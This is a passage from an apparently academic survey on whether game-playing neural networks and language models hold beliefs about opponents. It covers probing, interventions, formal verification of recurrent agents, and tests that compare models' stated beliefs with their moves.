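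Papazov and colleagues extracted controllers from such networks by grouping nearby hidden states, and proved in eight cases that the controller acts exactly as the expert does on inputs of any length. Proofs about the networks themselves need further assumptions about stability, which rule out the kind of drift that Kolen described and which Papazov and colleagues support with tests. This method is harder to apply to a policy that learned from rewards alone, because there is no original program to compare with the extracted one.

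Behavioural grouping is a problem for η¹ because it can merge the states a tester wants to separate. In the example game, P makes the same moves whether it is certain of f or thinks e and f are equally likely. If these two states never lead to different moves later, they end up in one group. The automaton also has no labels, so it may show that P is in state 2 at n2 and plays d from there, but not that state 2 amounts to expecting f.

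### Decoders and outside observers

Labels can come from a decoder, or probe, which is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. Two hidden states are grouped together if the decoder gives the same answer for both. In the toy case, the rule "n4 if h is above 0.5, otherwise n2" decodes the node and ignores the wording. This grouping preserves only the fact the researcher picked, whether or not the network uses it.

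A decoder for "C will play f" has an advantage over the knowledge definition because its output can be wrong. If it outputs f at n2 and C then plays e, the cause may be a false belief, or the decoder may have misread a hidden state that holds the correct prediction or no prediction at all. The definition of belief gives no way to decide between these explanations.

An observer can also attribute beliefs to P from its choices alone, without using the hidden state, by finding which expectations would make those choices the best ones. The method applies to people, programs and networks, and the beliefs it attributes can be false. It preserves P's choices only under the payoffs that the observer assumes, and, as with the human players, one choice fits a range of beliefs.

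| Source of the grouping | What it preserves | Can the attributed state be false? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality of hidden states | Every difference in the history that survives in the numbers | No | Which differences matter to the agent |
| Behaviour | All actions, as far as someone has tested them | No | What the states are about |
| Decoder | One chosen fact | Yes | Whether the agent uses the fact |
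| Observer's attribution | Choices, given assumed payoffs | Yes | Which of many suitable beliefs the agent has, if any |

### Verifying the network without mentioning beliefs

A tester can learn much of what they want to know without assigning beliefs to the agent. For example, whether P plays d at n2 under every wording is a question about the network and its environment. In 2018, Michael Akintunde, Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues published a method for computing which states a neural agent and its environment can reach together. In 2019, they extended it to recurrent networks by "unrolling" them, which means copying the network once for each time step and treating the copies as one large network without memory. A 2020 paper covered systems with several agents, but only agents without memory and properties with a time limit.

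Unrolled networks quickly become too large to check. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio replaced the unrolled copies with a direct description of the recurrent update and added a way to prove that a system stays safe forever. A 2025 method by Hosseini and colleagues covers several agents with memory and any property in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the lander eventually reaches the pad".

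They explain the core of the method with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- z′ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z), where z starts at 0

The task is to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. A fast method calculates a range for each number separately. It finds that y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, so z could grow by up to 1 per step and reach 3. This bound is too loose to prove the property. An exact method tracks how the numbers depend on each other. It represents each "max" by an on/off switch, and a solver searches for inputs and switch settings that violate the property. The solver finds none, because y₁ never exceeds y₂ and z therefore stays at 0. Hosseini and colleagues run the fast method first and use its ranges to fix as many switches as possible before running the exact method.

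They compared three methods on a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property was that the lander's angle is below π/30 after a given number of steps. The entries are times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct description (2023) | Combined method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
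| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | out of time | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 method as about tenfold for longer horizons, but their figures for ten steps show a factor of 3.5 to 4.1, depending on the angle. The gain over the 2019 method is much larger, about 170-fold at five steps.

For properties with a time limit, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether the property holds, as long as linear inequalities describe the network and the environment. Without a time limit, no algorithm can do so in every case. A proof is still possible if someone finds an invariant, which is a set of pairs of environment and hidden states that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. If the property is true throughout this set, it is true at every step.

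Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. Each check took less than 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the tool proved in 41 seconds that the pole stays within the tightest of four angle limits. It ran out of time on two of the looser limits, although a pole that stays within the tightest limit must also stay within those. Running time is therefore a poor guide to whether a property is true. In a test with two and four agents, each with two layers of eight units, running time grew almost exponentially as the number of steps rose to nine.

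Such checks apply to the network itself, but they only work for small networks and mostly for short horizons. The controllers of Hudák and colleagues can be checked in environments with half a million states and no time limit, but the result then applies to a substitute for the network.

The example game has a horizon of only four moves, so the exact method would suit it. A tester could check whether a small network conforms to [at2 ↦ d] for every input in a given range. The tester could not check the formula η¹, because the property language's basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment. Hosseini and colleagues add that one could easily include hidden states, but they had no need to reason about them.

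That extension would be useful here because a common type of decoder outputs "C will play f" if a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, w · h, exceeds a threshold t. That condition is a linear inequality, so the same solver could check the rule "at n2, play d if w · h > t, and otherwise play c". A positive result would show that the decoder's reading predicts P's move at n2 for every input in the range, including untested ones. The reading might still reflect something other than an expectation about C, such as the size of P's payoff after g.

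## Looking for beliefs inside trained networks

Researchers combine two experiments to find out what a hidden state contains and how the network uses it. They first train a probe to predict a chosen fact, such as the opponent's next move, from the hidden state. They then alter the hidden state so that the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's action changes too.

### Probes and interventions

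A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score:

l_k = w_k · h

Here h is the hidden state and w_k is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts these weights on recorded examples while the network stays fixed. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. If the only answers are e and f, this reduces to the earlier threshold test, w · h > t, with w = w_f − w_e. Adding a positive multiple of w to h moves the reading towards f, and subtracting it moves the reading towards e.

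A probe can be highly accurate even if the network does not use the fact being probed. Suppose P's hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if C has mostly played f in earlier games and 0 otherwise, and the second is P's payoff after g. If P plays d whenever the second number is above 3, a probe with w = (1, 0) and t = 0.5 reads C's record perfectly, but changing the first number from 1 to 0 does not change P's move. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that, in networks that process language, probes recovered a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the property could help the network with its task.

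The probe may also compute the fact on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that probes, especially nonlinear ones, can score well by memorizing surface patterns, which is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which every word gets a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing. The results of this control can be hard to interpret from accuracy alone. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. The difference became obvious only when researchers measured how many bits were needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, which was 85,000 for the real task and 470,000 for the random one.

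Intervening on a network's hidden state directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds there. Researchers can add the probe's weights to the hidden state, replace the state with one from a run on another input (activation patching), or delete the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property and measures how much worse the network then does at its main task. Any large change can disrupt a network, so these experiments also need a control, such as a random change of the same size.

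### The current position

P's strategy formulas contain an address, such as ⟨b⁻⟩root, so P's hidden state has to carry some information about where play is. The best-known evidence that a network can work out a position comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models). Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move can flip discs, so a list of moves does not by itself show the position.

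Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on a network with random weights. The probes therefore classified almost three quarters of the squares correctly even on an untrained network. Linear probes did poorly until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

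*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probe scores with a floor, the accuracy someone could reach from the placement of discs without calculating any flips. The linear probe scored 0.745 when the labels were black, white and empty. This is below the floor, so it is no evidence that the network calculates flips. When the labels were mine, theirs and empty, the linear probe scored 0.986, which closed 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

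When Li and colleagues altered the decoded board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work makes this edit by adding probe weights, and *MetaOthello* (2026) adds them at all eight layers at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that editing one layer may not be enough because the network builds up the board over several layers while other layers are already using it.

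*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a weaker connection between the decoded board and the model's predictions. Attacking the board probe was not an effective way to find move sequences that lead a model to predict an illegal move, and the decoded board was more accurate than the model's predictions. However, the probe read the final layer, where the next move may already be determined and the board may be left over from earlier steps. The result therefore does not contradict the findings from editing Othello-GPT, since those edits reach earlier layers.

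### The player's own later move

Both η¹ and η² require P to believe that P will play g at n4. Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, offers good evidence for this kind of belief because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do.

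The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 board. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from, if at all, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, so it needed only 160 weights (32 × 5). The probes far outperformed others that Bush and colleagues trained on the visible board, so the network's processing contributed to their accuracy. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate.

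For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the right direction to the first square of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and averaged the figures over five trained or five random probes.

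| Layer | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Almost any large change to the squares on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid that route. The third-layer box results are the most convincing, because random changes rarely produced the long route there.

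*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network forms its plans. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its hidden state, and its weights extend these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps. Because this account describes the network's own weights, it also answers the worry that a probe might be constructing the plan.

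Sokoban has no opponent, so results from it can support only the part of η¹ about P's own later move. Chess has an opponent, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela, a strong chess network, on difficult puzzles. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and the hidden state on that move's target square was unusually important for Leela's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are also Leela's own.

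The result is less clear for the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's replies. Probes found information about them, but patching did not clearly show that Leela uses it. Even a positive result would not distinguish a network that calculates the best reply from one that predicts what this opponent will do, because in a puzzle with one best line the expected reply is also the best reply.

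A representation can also matter without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles on which Leela fails and concluded that learned habits override its look-ahead. Similarly, a P that expects f could have a habit of playing c strong enough to override that expectation.

### What the opponent will do

For η¹, the most important belief is P's prediction of C's move at n3. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar prediction in a cooperative cooking game. They trained recurrent agents with partners that prepared ingredients and served soup at different speeds. An agent could not see these speeds directly, but it could decide which task its partner worked on.

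Linear probes decoded the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state, more accurately as an episode went on. The probes did much worse when Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents that could not assign tasks. A trainer who wants P to form a prediction about C should therefore make sure that P's best move depends on that prediction. If every opponent in training plays f after b, P can learn to play d without predicting anything.

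The comparison also included agents trained with a single unchanging partner. Probes predicted partners' speeds better from these agents' hidden states than from those of the agents that could not assign tasks, even though the single-partner agents had never needed to tell partners apart. A hidden state can therefore carry information about another player just because that player affects what the agent sees. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so their probes do not show how the agents use this information.

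In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) also ran interventions. They tested three language models with up to 70 billion parameters in several games. In the simplest, a model and an opponent repeatedly chose between actions A and B, and the opponent played each action with a fixed probability. The model received the payoffs and all earlier moves but not these probabilities. A linear probe predicted the probabilities from the hidden state just before the model answered.

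Sobotka and colleagues then added the probe's weights to push the model towards a different view of its opponent's strategy. They compared its play with how it would play if the opponent really had that strategy. The change brought the two closer in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In a poker game where the probe read the opponent's card, the figure for one of the models was only about 50%.

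Even a small shift in the right direction counts as a success in these figures, so 70% does not mean the model's action changed in 70% of trials. It is also uncertain how much the model had to infer. A linear predictor that used only the facts in the prompt was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, because the strategy is close to the share of A and B moves so far. It was near chance for the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which require more calculation.

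The models also made poor use of the decoded information. In about 95% of games, playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. One cause was a bias toward actions labelled A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. The low payoffs could mean that the models had accurate beliefs and acted on them badly, or that the probe had found information that was never the models' belief about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues favour the first explanation, because every later part of the network could read the same information with a simple linear step. But this shows only that the information was available to the rest of the network, not that the model believed it.

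They define an internal belief as the most accurate information about the game that a linear probe can read at a given moment, and say that this need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. Because the probe is trained to predict the truth, its errors are hard to interpret as false beliefs. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports errors that are easier to recognize as false beliefs. A model playing against an opponent that always copied its previous move ended its reasoning with the wrong view of that opponent in almost half of the rounds. As both sides kept defecting, the model increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects. Its final action was consistent with its belief in most games, but this is a correlation, not the result of an intervention.

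### Degrees of belief

P's choice in the example game depends on whether P thinks the probability of f is above one third, so a probe that reads probabilities would be more useful than one that outputs only e or f. Researchers have found such probabilities in transformers trained on sequences from artificial processes. Each process has a hidden condition that affects which symbols it produces. An ideal observer would track the probability of each condition, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

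*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbols from two processes that influence each other, much as players do. A linear probe recovered the belief state for each process, explaining at least 99.2% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.992). *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found belief states in ordinary language models given similar sequences of symbols. Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states explained almost none of the variation.

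The fit is much weaker in more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in a set of documents. The probe reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer and identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control model had a low R² but still guessed the value better than chance, so better-than-chance guesses are not enough to show that a network tracks the probabilities.

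A network may not use a belief state to make its predictions, even if the state can be decoded well. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested both and found that how well a representation could be decoded did not match how much it affected the prediction. The representation with the greatest causal effect corresponded to a method that predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols. A network that works like this could predict f after a run of f moves without representing what kind of player C is.

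### Beliefs about beliefs

The forward-induction story requires P to think that C expects h while P intends to play g. A network that represents this needs separate places for its own view and C's. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looked for this separation using stories where a character lacks some information that the reader has. It applied probes to individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could predict what an all-knowing reader would believe, but on most heads they predicted the character's belief no better than a baseline. Linear probes on certain heads could predict both the reader's belief and the character's.

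This is evidence for a formula that nests one belief operator inside another, with the model in P's role and the character in C's. It also covers a case the 2018 language rules out, where the character is wrong and the reader knows it. But the character's beliefs in these stories are about the world, while C's belief in τ² is about what P will do, so P would have to represent itself as C sees it.

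### When does an internal state count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for how language models represent whether sentences are true. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The last column adapts the standards to a network in P's role.

| Standard | What it requires of a language model | What it would require of P |
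|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The probe reads f against opponents who reliably play f |
| Coherence | Beliefs fit together logically and survive rewording | A reading of f excludes e, whichever wording describes n2 |
| Uniformity | The same decoder works across subjects | The same w and t work for other payoffs |
| Use | The model's output depends on the representation as it would on a belief | Changing the reading changes P's move as the payoffs require |

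Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can identify their mistakes. They reject the weaker requirement that beliefs be reasonable because it is much harder to test.

Accuracy alone is still a poor guide to whether a probe has found a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is not enough either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can give much the same results on the test data as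 one that tracks "this is true". Similarly, a probe meant to detect P's belief that "C will play f" could instead be tracking "C has mostly played f so far" or "d is my best move".

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence against uniformity: the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity as a practical standard because, without it, nobody could read beliefs on subjects where the answer is unknown. They add that better methods may find order where simple probes do not. Uniformity is easier to meet in the example game, where η¹ concerns one prediction at one node.

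Some critics reject the whole search, arguing that language models only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, since keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) also argues that representations drive part of these models' behaviour, and that memorized patterns cannot explain all of it.

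Interpretationists raise a different objection. They hold that a system has a belief if its actions fit the hypothesis that it is rational and has that belief, whatever its internal states look like. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates beliefs from models' responses to different prompts and concludes that these estimates help to predict what capable models do. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation. They examine internal states anyway because a language model's behaviour is limited and its internal states are fully accessible. The first reason is weaker for a game-playing agent, which has clear actions and payoffs. Even so, a choice of d fits any probability of f above one third, and an intervention could narrow that range.

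Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change sensibly over time. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in decoded beliefs matched the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. In their matrix games, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. A tester should therefore check a probe that decodes P's expectations at several points in a long series of games.

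### A test for η¹

To test whether a trained player plays d because it expects f, a tester needs games in which P expects f and games in which P expects e. A single game cannot supply both if P's input at n2 is always the same. P could instead play a series of games against each opponent and remember the earlier ones. Some opponents would usually play e after d and others f, and all would often open with b. The tester could then proceed as follows:

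1. Train a linear probe to predict C's next move from P's hidden state at n2.
2. Test it on opponents who suddenly change their habits. If C has always played f and now plays e, the probe should still read f, because P has no way of knowing about the change.
3. Select cases where the probe reads f and P plays d.
4. Replace the hidden state h with h′ = h − 2((w · h − t)/(w · w))w, and let P choose again.

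The last step reverses the sign of w · h − t, so the reading changes from f to e with the same margin. If P's prediction guides its move, the move should change from d to c. When P expects e, the opposite change should turn c into d.

If the probe also estimates probabilities, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h − t))), the size of the change gives a more precise prediction. Step 4 then changes the probability of f from p to 1 − p. If P thinks f is 90% likely, the probability drops to 10%, and P should switch to c. If P thinks f is 60% likely, the probability drops only to 40%, which is still above one third, so P should stay with d.

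Even if P switches from d to c, the probe may have found P's decision rather than its prediction, because in these games P plays d whenever it expects f. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar ambiguity, in which hidden states were copied between pairs of game boards with different best moves. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made a language model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the copied state came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The controls rule out general disruption, but a state so close to the output may already contain the chosen move.

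A second game can separate the prediction from the decision. Suppose P also learns a version in which P gets 2 after c, 4 after e, 1 after g and 0 after h. In this version, d is the better move if C will play e, and c is better if C will play f. The same change to the hidden state should have opposite effects in the two games.

| What the probe's direction represents | Example game, P expects f | Second game, P expects f |
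|---|---|---|
| P's prediction of C's move, which P uses | d becomes c | c becomes d |
| P's decision to play d | d becomes c | c stays c |
| Information that P does not use | d stays d | c stays c |

The tester should also apply random changes of the same size and check that P still intends to play g at n4 after the switch, since η¹ and η² both require it. If P is a language model, the tester should also vary the moves' names, because language models are biased toward certain letters.

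Sobotka and colleagues come closest to this test. In their matrix games, they changed the model's view of the opponent's strategy, but both players moved at the same time. In their poker game, the players took turns, but the probe read the opponent's secret card rather than their next move. There seems to be no published test that switches a prediction of the opponent's next move in a turn-taking game. If the test failed, P might still have the belief, stored in several layers or in a form that a linear probe misses. Success in both games would be good evidence that P plays d because it expects f, which P's moves alone could not show.

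Even then, P's expectation would come from C's record. To find out whether P also reasons forward from the move b, the tester could remove the record and lower C's payoff after a from 3 to 1, so that C gives up nothing by playing b and e. If P reasons by forward induction, the probe's reading at n2 should be f when the payoff is 3 and e when it is 1. If P reasons backward, the reading should be e in both cases.

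## Testing language models on belief and choice in games

Many language models run only on their developers' servers, so an outside tester cannot probe or alter their hidden states. The tester can still prompt such a model to predict what C will do, observe the model's own move at n2, and compare the two.

### The protocol in the example game

The model plays P. It receives the tree and the payoffs in words and learns that C has played b. The tester then asks three questions, each in a new conversation:

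1. If you play d, how likely is C to play f next?
2. Do you play c or d?
3. If C plays f after d, do you play g or h?

If the third answer is g, a model that maximizes its expected payoff should play d when its first answer is above 1/3 and c when it is below, by the same calculation as for the human players.

Separate conversations keep the answers from influencing each other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking people for a belief can change what they do next, and that separate contexts avoid this problem with language models. The first question begins "if you play d" because C moves at n3 only in that case. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), a paper on experiments with people, notes that a question about another player's move can depend on the subject's own action. Some experimenters avoid this dependence by asking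 about the response to every possible action.

If a model always plays d, its choice is consistent with any forecast above 1/3, so the tester needs more than one game. Raising P's payoff after c from 2 to 3 raises the threshold to 2/3. A model that gives f a probability of 1/2 in both versions should play d in the first and c in the second. The tester has to ask for the forecast in each version, since changing the payoff may change the forecast.

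To relate the answers to η¹, the tester has to turn a probability into an outright belief. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) counts a player as believing a claim if the player gives it a probability above some threshold. The last column below uses a threshold of 0.9.

| Stated probability of f | Move with the higher expected payoff | Does P believe that C will not play e? |
|---|---|---|
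| 0.2 | c | No |
| 0.5 | d | No |
| 0.95 | d | Yes |

A model that states 0.5 and plays d is thus consistent without following η¹.

### What a mismatch could mean

Suppose the model states 0.45 and plays c. It may simply dislike risk, or have some other goal than winning points. Yamin and colleagues have a way to test stated beliefs without assuming any goals. Applied to n2, it has two parts:

- The share of d should rise as the stated probability of f rises, wherever the switch happens.
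- Among games with the same stated probability, the model's move should not help to predict what C will do.

For example, among the games in which the model states 0.5, C's plan might contain f in 70% of those where the model plays d and in 30% of those where it plays c. The model's moves would then reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. The second check is not enough alone, because a model that states random numbers and moves at random passes it.

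The wording of the questions may also cause a mismatch. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, recorded how often models made the same move whatever cards they held. In a simple poker game, one model did so between 0% and 37% of the time with an earlier version of the prompts and 100% of the time with a later one. Another model did so less often with the later version.

A model may also remember the textbook answer to a well-known game and play it regardless of its forecast. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two studies from 2026 that point to such recall. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on named games. In the other, models kept playing the usual strategy even after the payoffs were changed to make it wrong.

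Finally, the model's choice may not depend on the probability it states. A tester can check this by putting a forecast into the prompt, such as "C plays f 80% of the time", and seeing whether the move follows it. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses this design in a trust game, giving the model either its own earlier belief or a different one. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 could follow supplied rules about an opponent almost exactly, and that supplied beliefs guided its decisions more reliably than the beliefs it reported itself. A model that passes this test can act on a supplied forecast but may not form one on its own.

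### Do stated beliefs and actions agree?

Kingston and colleagues come close to the protocol by asking models for a belief at every decision. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407. The models played five games with hidden information: two simplified forms of poker, Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players do not see each other's moves. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and made about 1.19 million decisions. After each decision, the researchers used a separate call to ask the model how likely the opponent was to have each possible card or position.

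Kingston and colleagues then worked out which actions were best given these answers. The models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on such actions, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. Part of that agreement was luck, because a model that always makes the same move will sometimes pick one of these actions by chance. When a model mostly responded to what it saw, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

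Even this does not prove that the models ignored their beliefs. The question about beliefs assumed an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the question about the action did not describe the opponent, so a model could answer both sensibly and still look inconsistent. The three models are also small and date from 2024, so these figures are no guide to current leading models.

Sobotka and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for beliefs and also asked the models to state them. In four of five tasks, the stated beliefs were less accurate than those decoded by a probe, so a model that states a poor forecast may still have the information for a better one. Beliefs written into the prompt affected the models' moves more than the decoded beliefs did, but did not consistently raise payoffs.

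Actions can also change while the stated belief barely changes. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), agents received fabricated evidence about unanswerable questions. Their rate of committing to a decision rose by 48 percentage points, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. A test that checked only the probabilities would have missed the change in decisions.

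Models' actions agree much more closely with their stated probabilities in the most capable models. Yamin and colleagues tested several families of models on medical diagnosis. The models' actions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the most capable models.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports a similar trend, using thresholds much like the one at n2. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above 33%, some said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and some offered a bet at 2:1 odds. All three imply the same threshold. The study covers kidney disease, the outcomes of social science experiments, and hidden roles in the party game Werewolf. In each area, every model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases.

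The researchers estimated a single degree of belief per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. These predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but weaker models' choices followed the estimated belief only loosely. The method also predicted the strongest models' choices under kinds of instruction that it had not been fitted on. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the estimated belief, which supports using them in the protocol. But none of the three tasks required models to predict an opponent's next move, so the result may not carry over to n2.

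### Sequential games and depth of reasoning

The centipede game, in which the first player should stop at once by backward induction, is a natural test for models as well as people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a version with six nodes and records the model's probabilities for Take and Pass at each one. These probabilities show much more of a strategy than a single playthrough does, because play can stop before the later nodes. If a model passes with probability 0.8 at every node, a game between two copies of it has a 26% chance of reaching the end (0.8⁶).

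The study uses two versions of the game. If both players always pass, one version ends with zero and the other with an equal split. Backward induction prescribes Take at the first node in both, so a model that passes more often in the second version is responding to something other than backward induction. The paper's title indicates that giving models a social value orientation (a measure of how much a player cares about the other's payoff) improves their behavioural alignment. Passing is therefore uncertain evidence of a model's beliefs, because the model may pass out of concern for the other player without expecting anything in return.

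In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. The researchers assigned each agent an attitude. Fair agents opened with a fair strategy in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents with a greedy one in 896 of 899, and selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899. These attitudes, which the paper calls beliefs, are goals rather than forecasts. The results therefore show that the agents followed instructions about what to want, but η¹ does not include goals.

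The two moves at n2 can separate at most two depths of reasoning about an opponent, so a tester needs more moves to study how deeply a model reasons. Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which nearly every depth up to ten leads to a different action. The players choose simultaneously rather than in turns. In one game, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the opponent's gets 24 extra points, and one whose number is exactly 1 below gets 8 extra.

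A level-0 player ignores the opponent and picks 70. A level-1 player expects 70 and picks 68, a level-2 player expects 68 and picks 66, and so on. The models either learned the opponent's level from a description or could look up 30 of its past moves, which included random errors. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first with the description and then with the past moves at the lowest error setting. Each percentage is based on about 200 trials, or 180 in the ring game.

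| Model | Number game | All-pay auction | Demand game | Five-player ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

With a description, three of the four models did well. In the first three games, a model could get most answers by continuing a simple series such as 70, 68, 66. This doesn't work in the ring game, where the series runs 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jumps to 18. Above level 4, Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one level short. The prompts also changed at that point, from describing the opponent in words to naming its level, so the wording may have contributed.

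Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the written reasoning and extracted the move each player expected from its opponent. When the prompt described the opponent, the expected moves and the actions implied the same depth of reasoning in almost every case. Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers came from reasoning through the wrong number of levels, though its individual steps were mostly correct.

The scoring may help explain the low scores with past moves, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as a failure to infer the opponent's level. It treats the opponent's most common move as certain, although the opponent makes errors. In the auction, both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. Under Zhang and Sarkar's formula for the past moves, an opponent whose usual bid is 4 makes that bid only 63% of the time and mostly bids higher otherwise. Bidding 5 counts as correct and earns 4.0 on average,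 while bidding 6 earns 4.9.

The models' answers in the auction fit this explanation, since 78% to 90% of them were within one level of the target. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. Against an opponent who usually demands 16, the answer counted as correct earns 5.6 on average, but a demand of 12 earns 8.9. Many of the recorded errors may therefore be better moves than the answers counted as correct.

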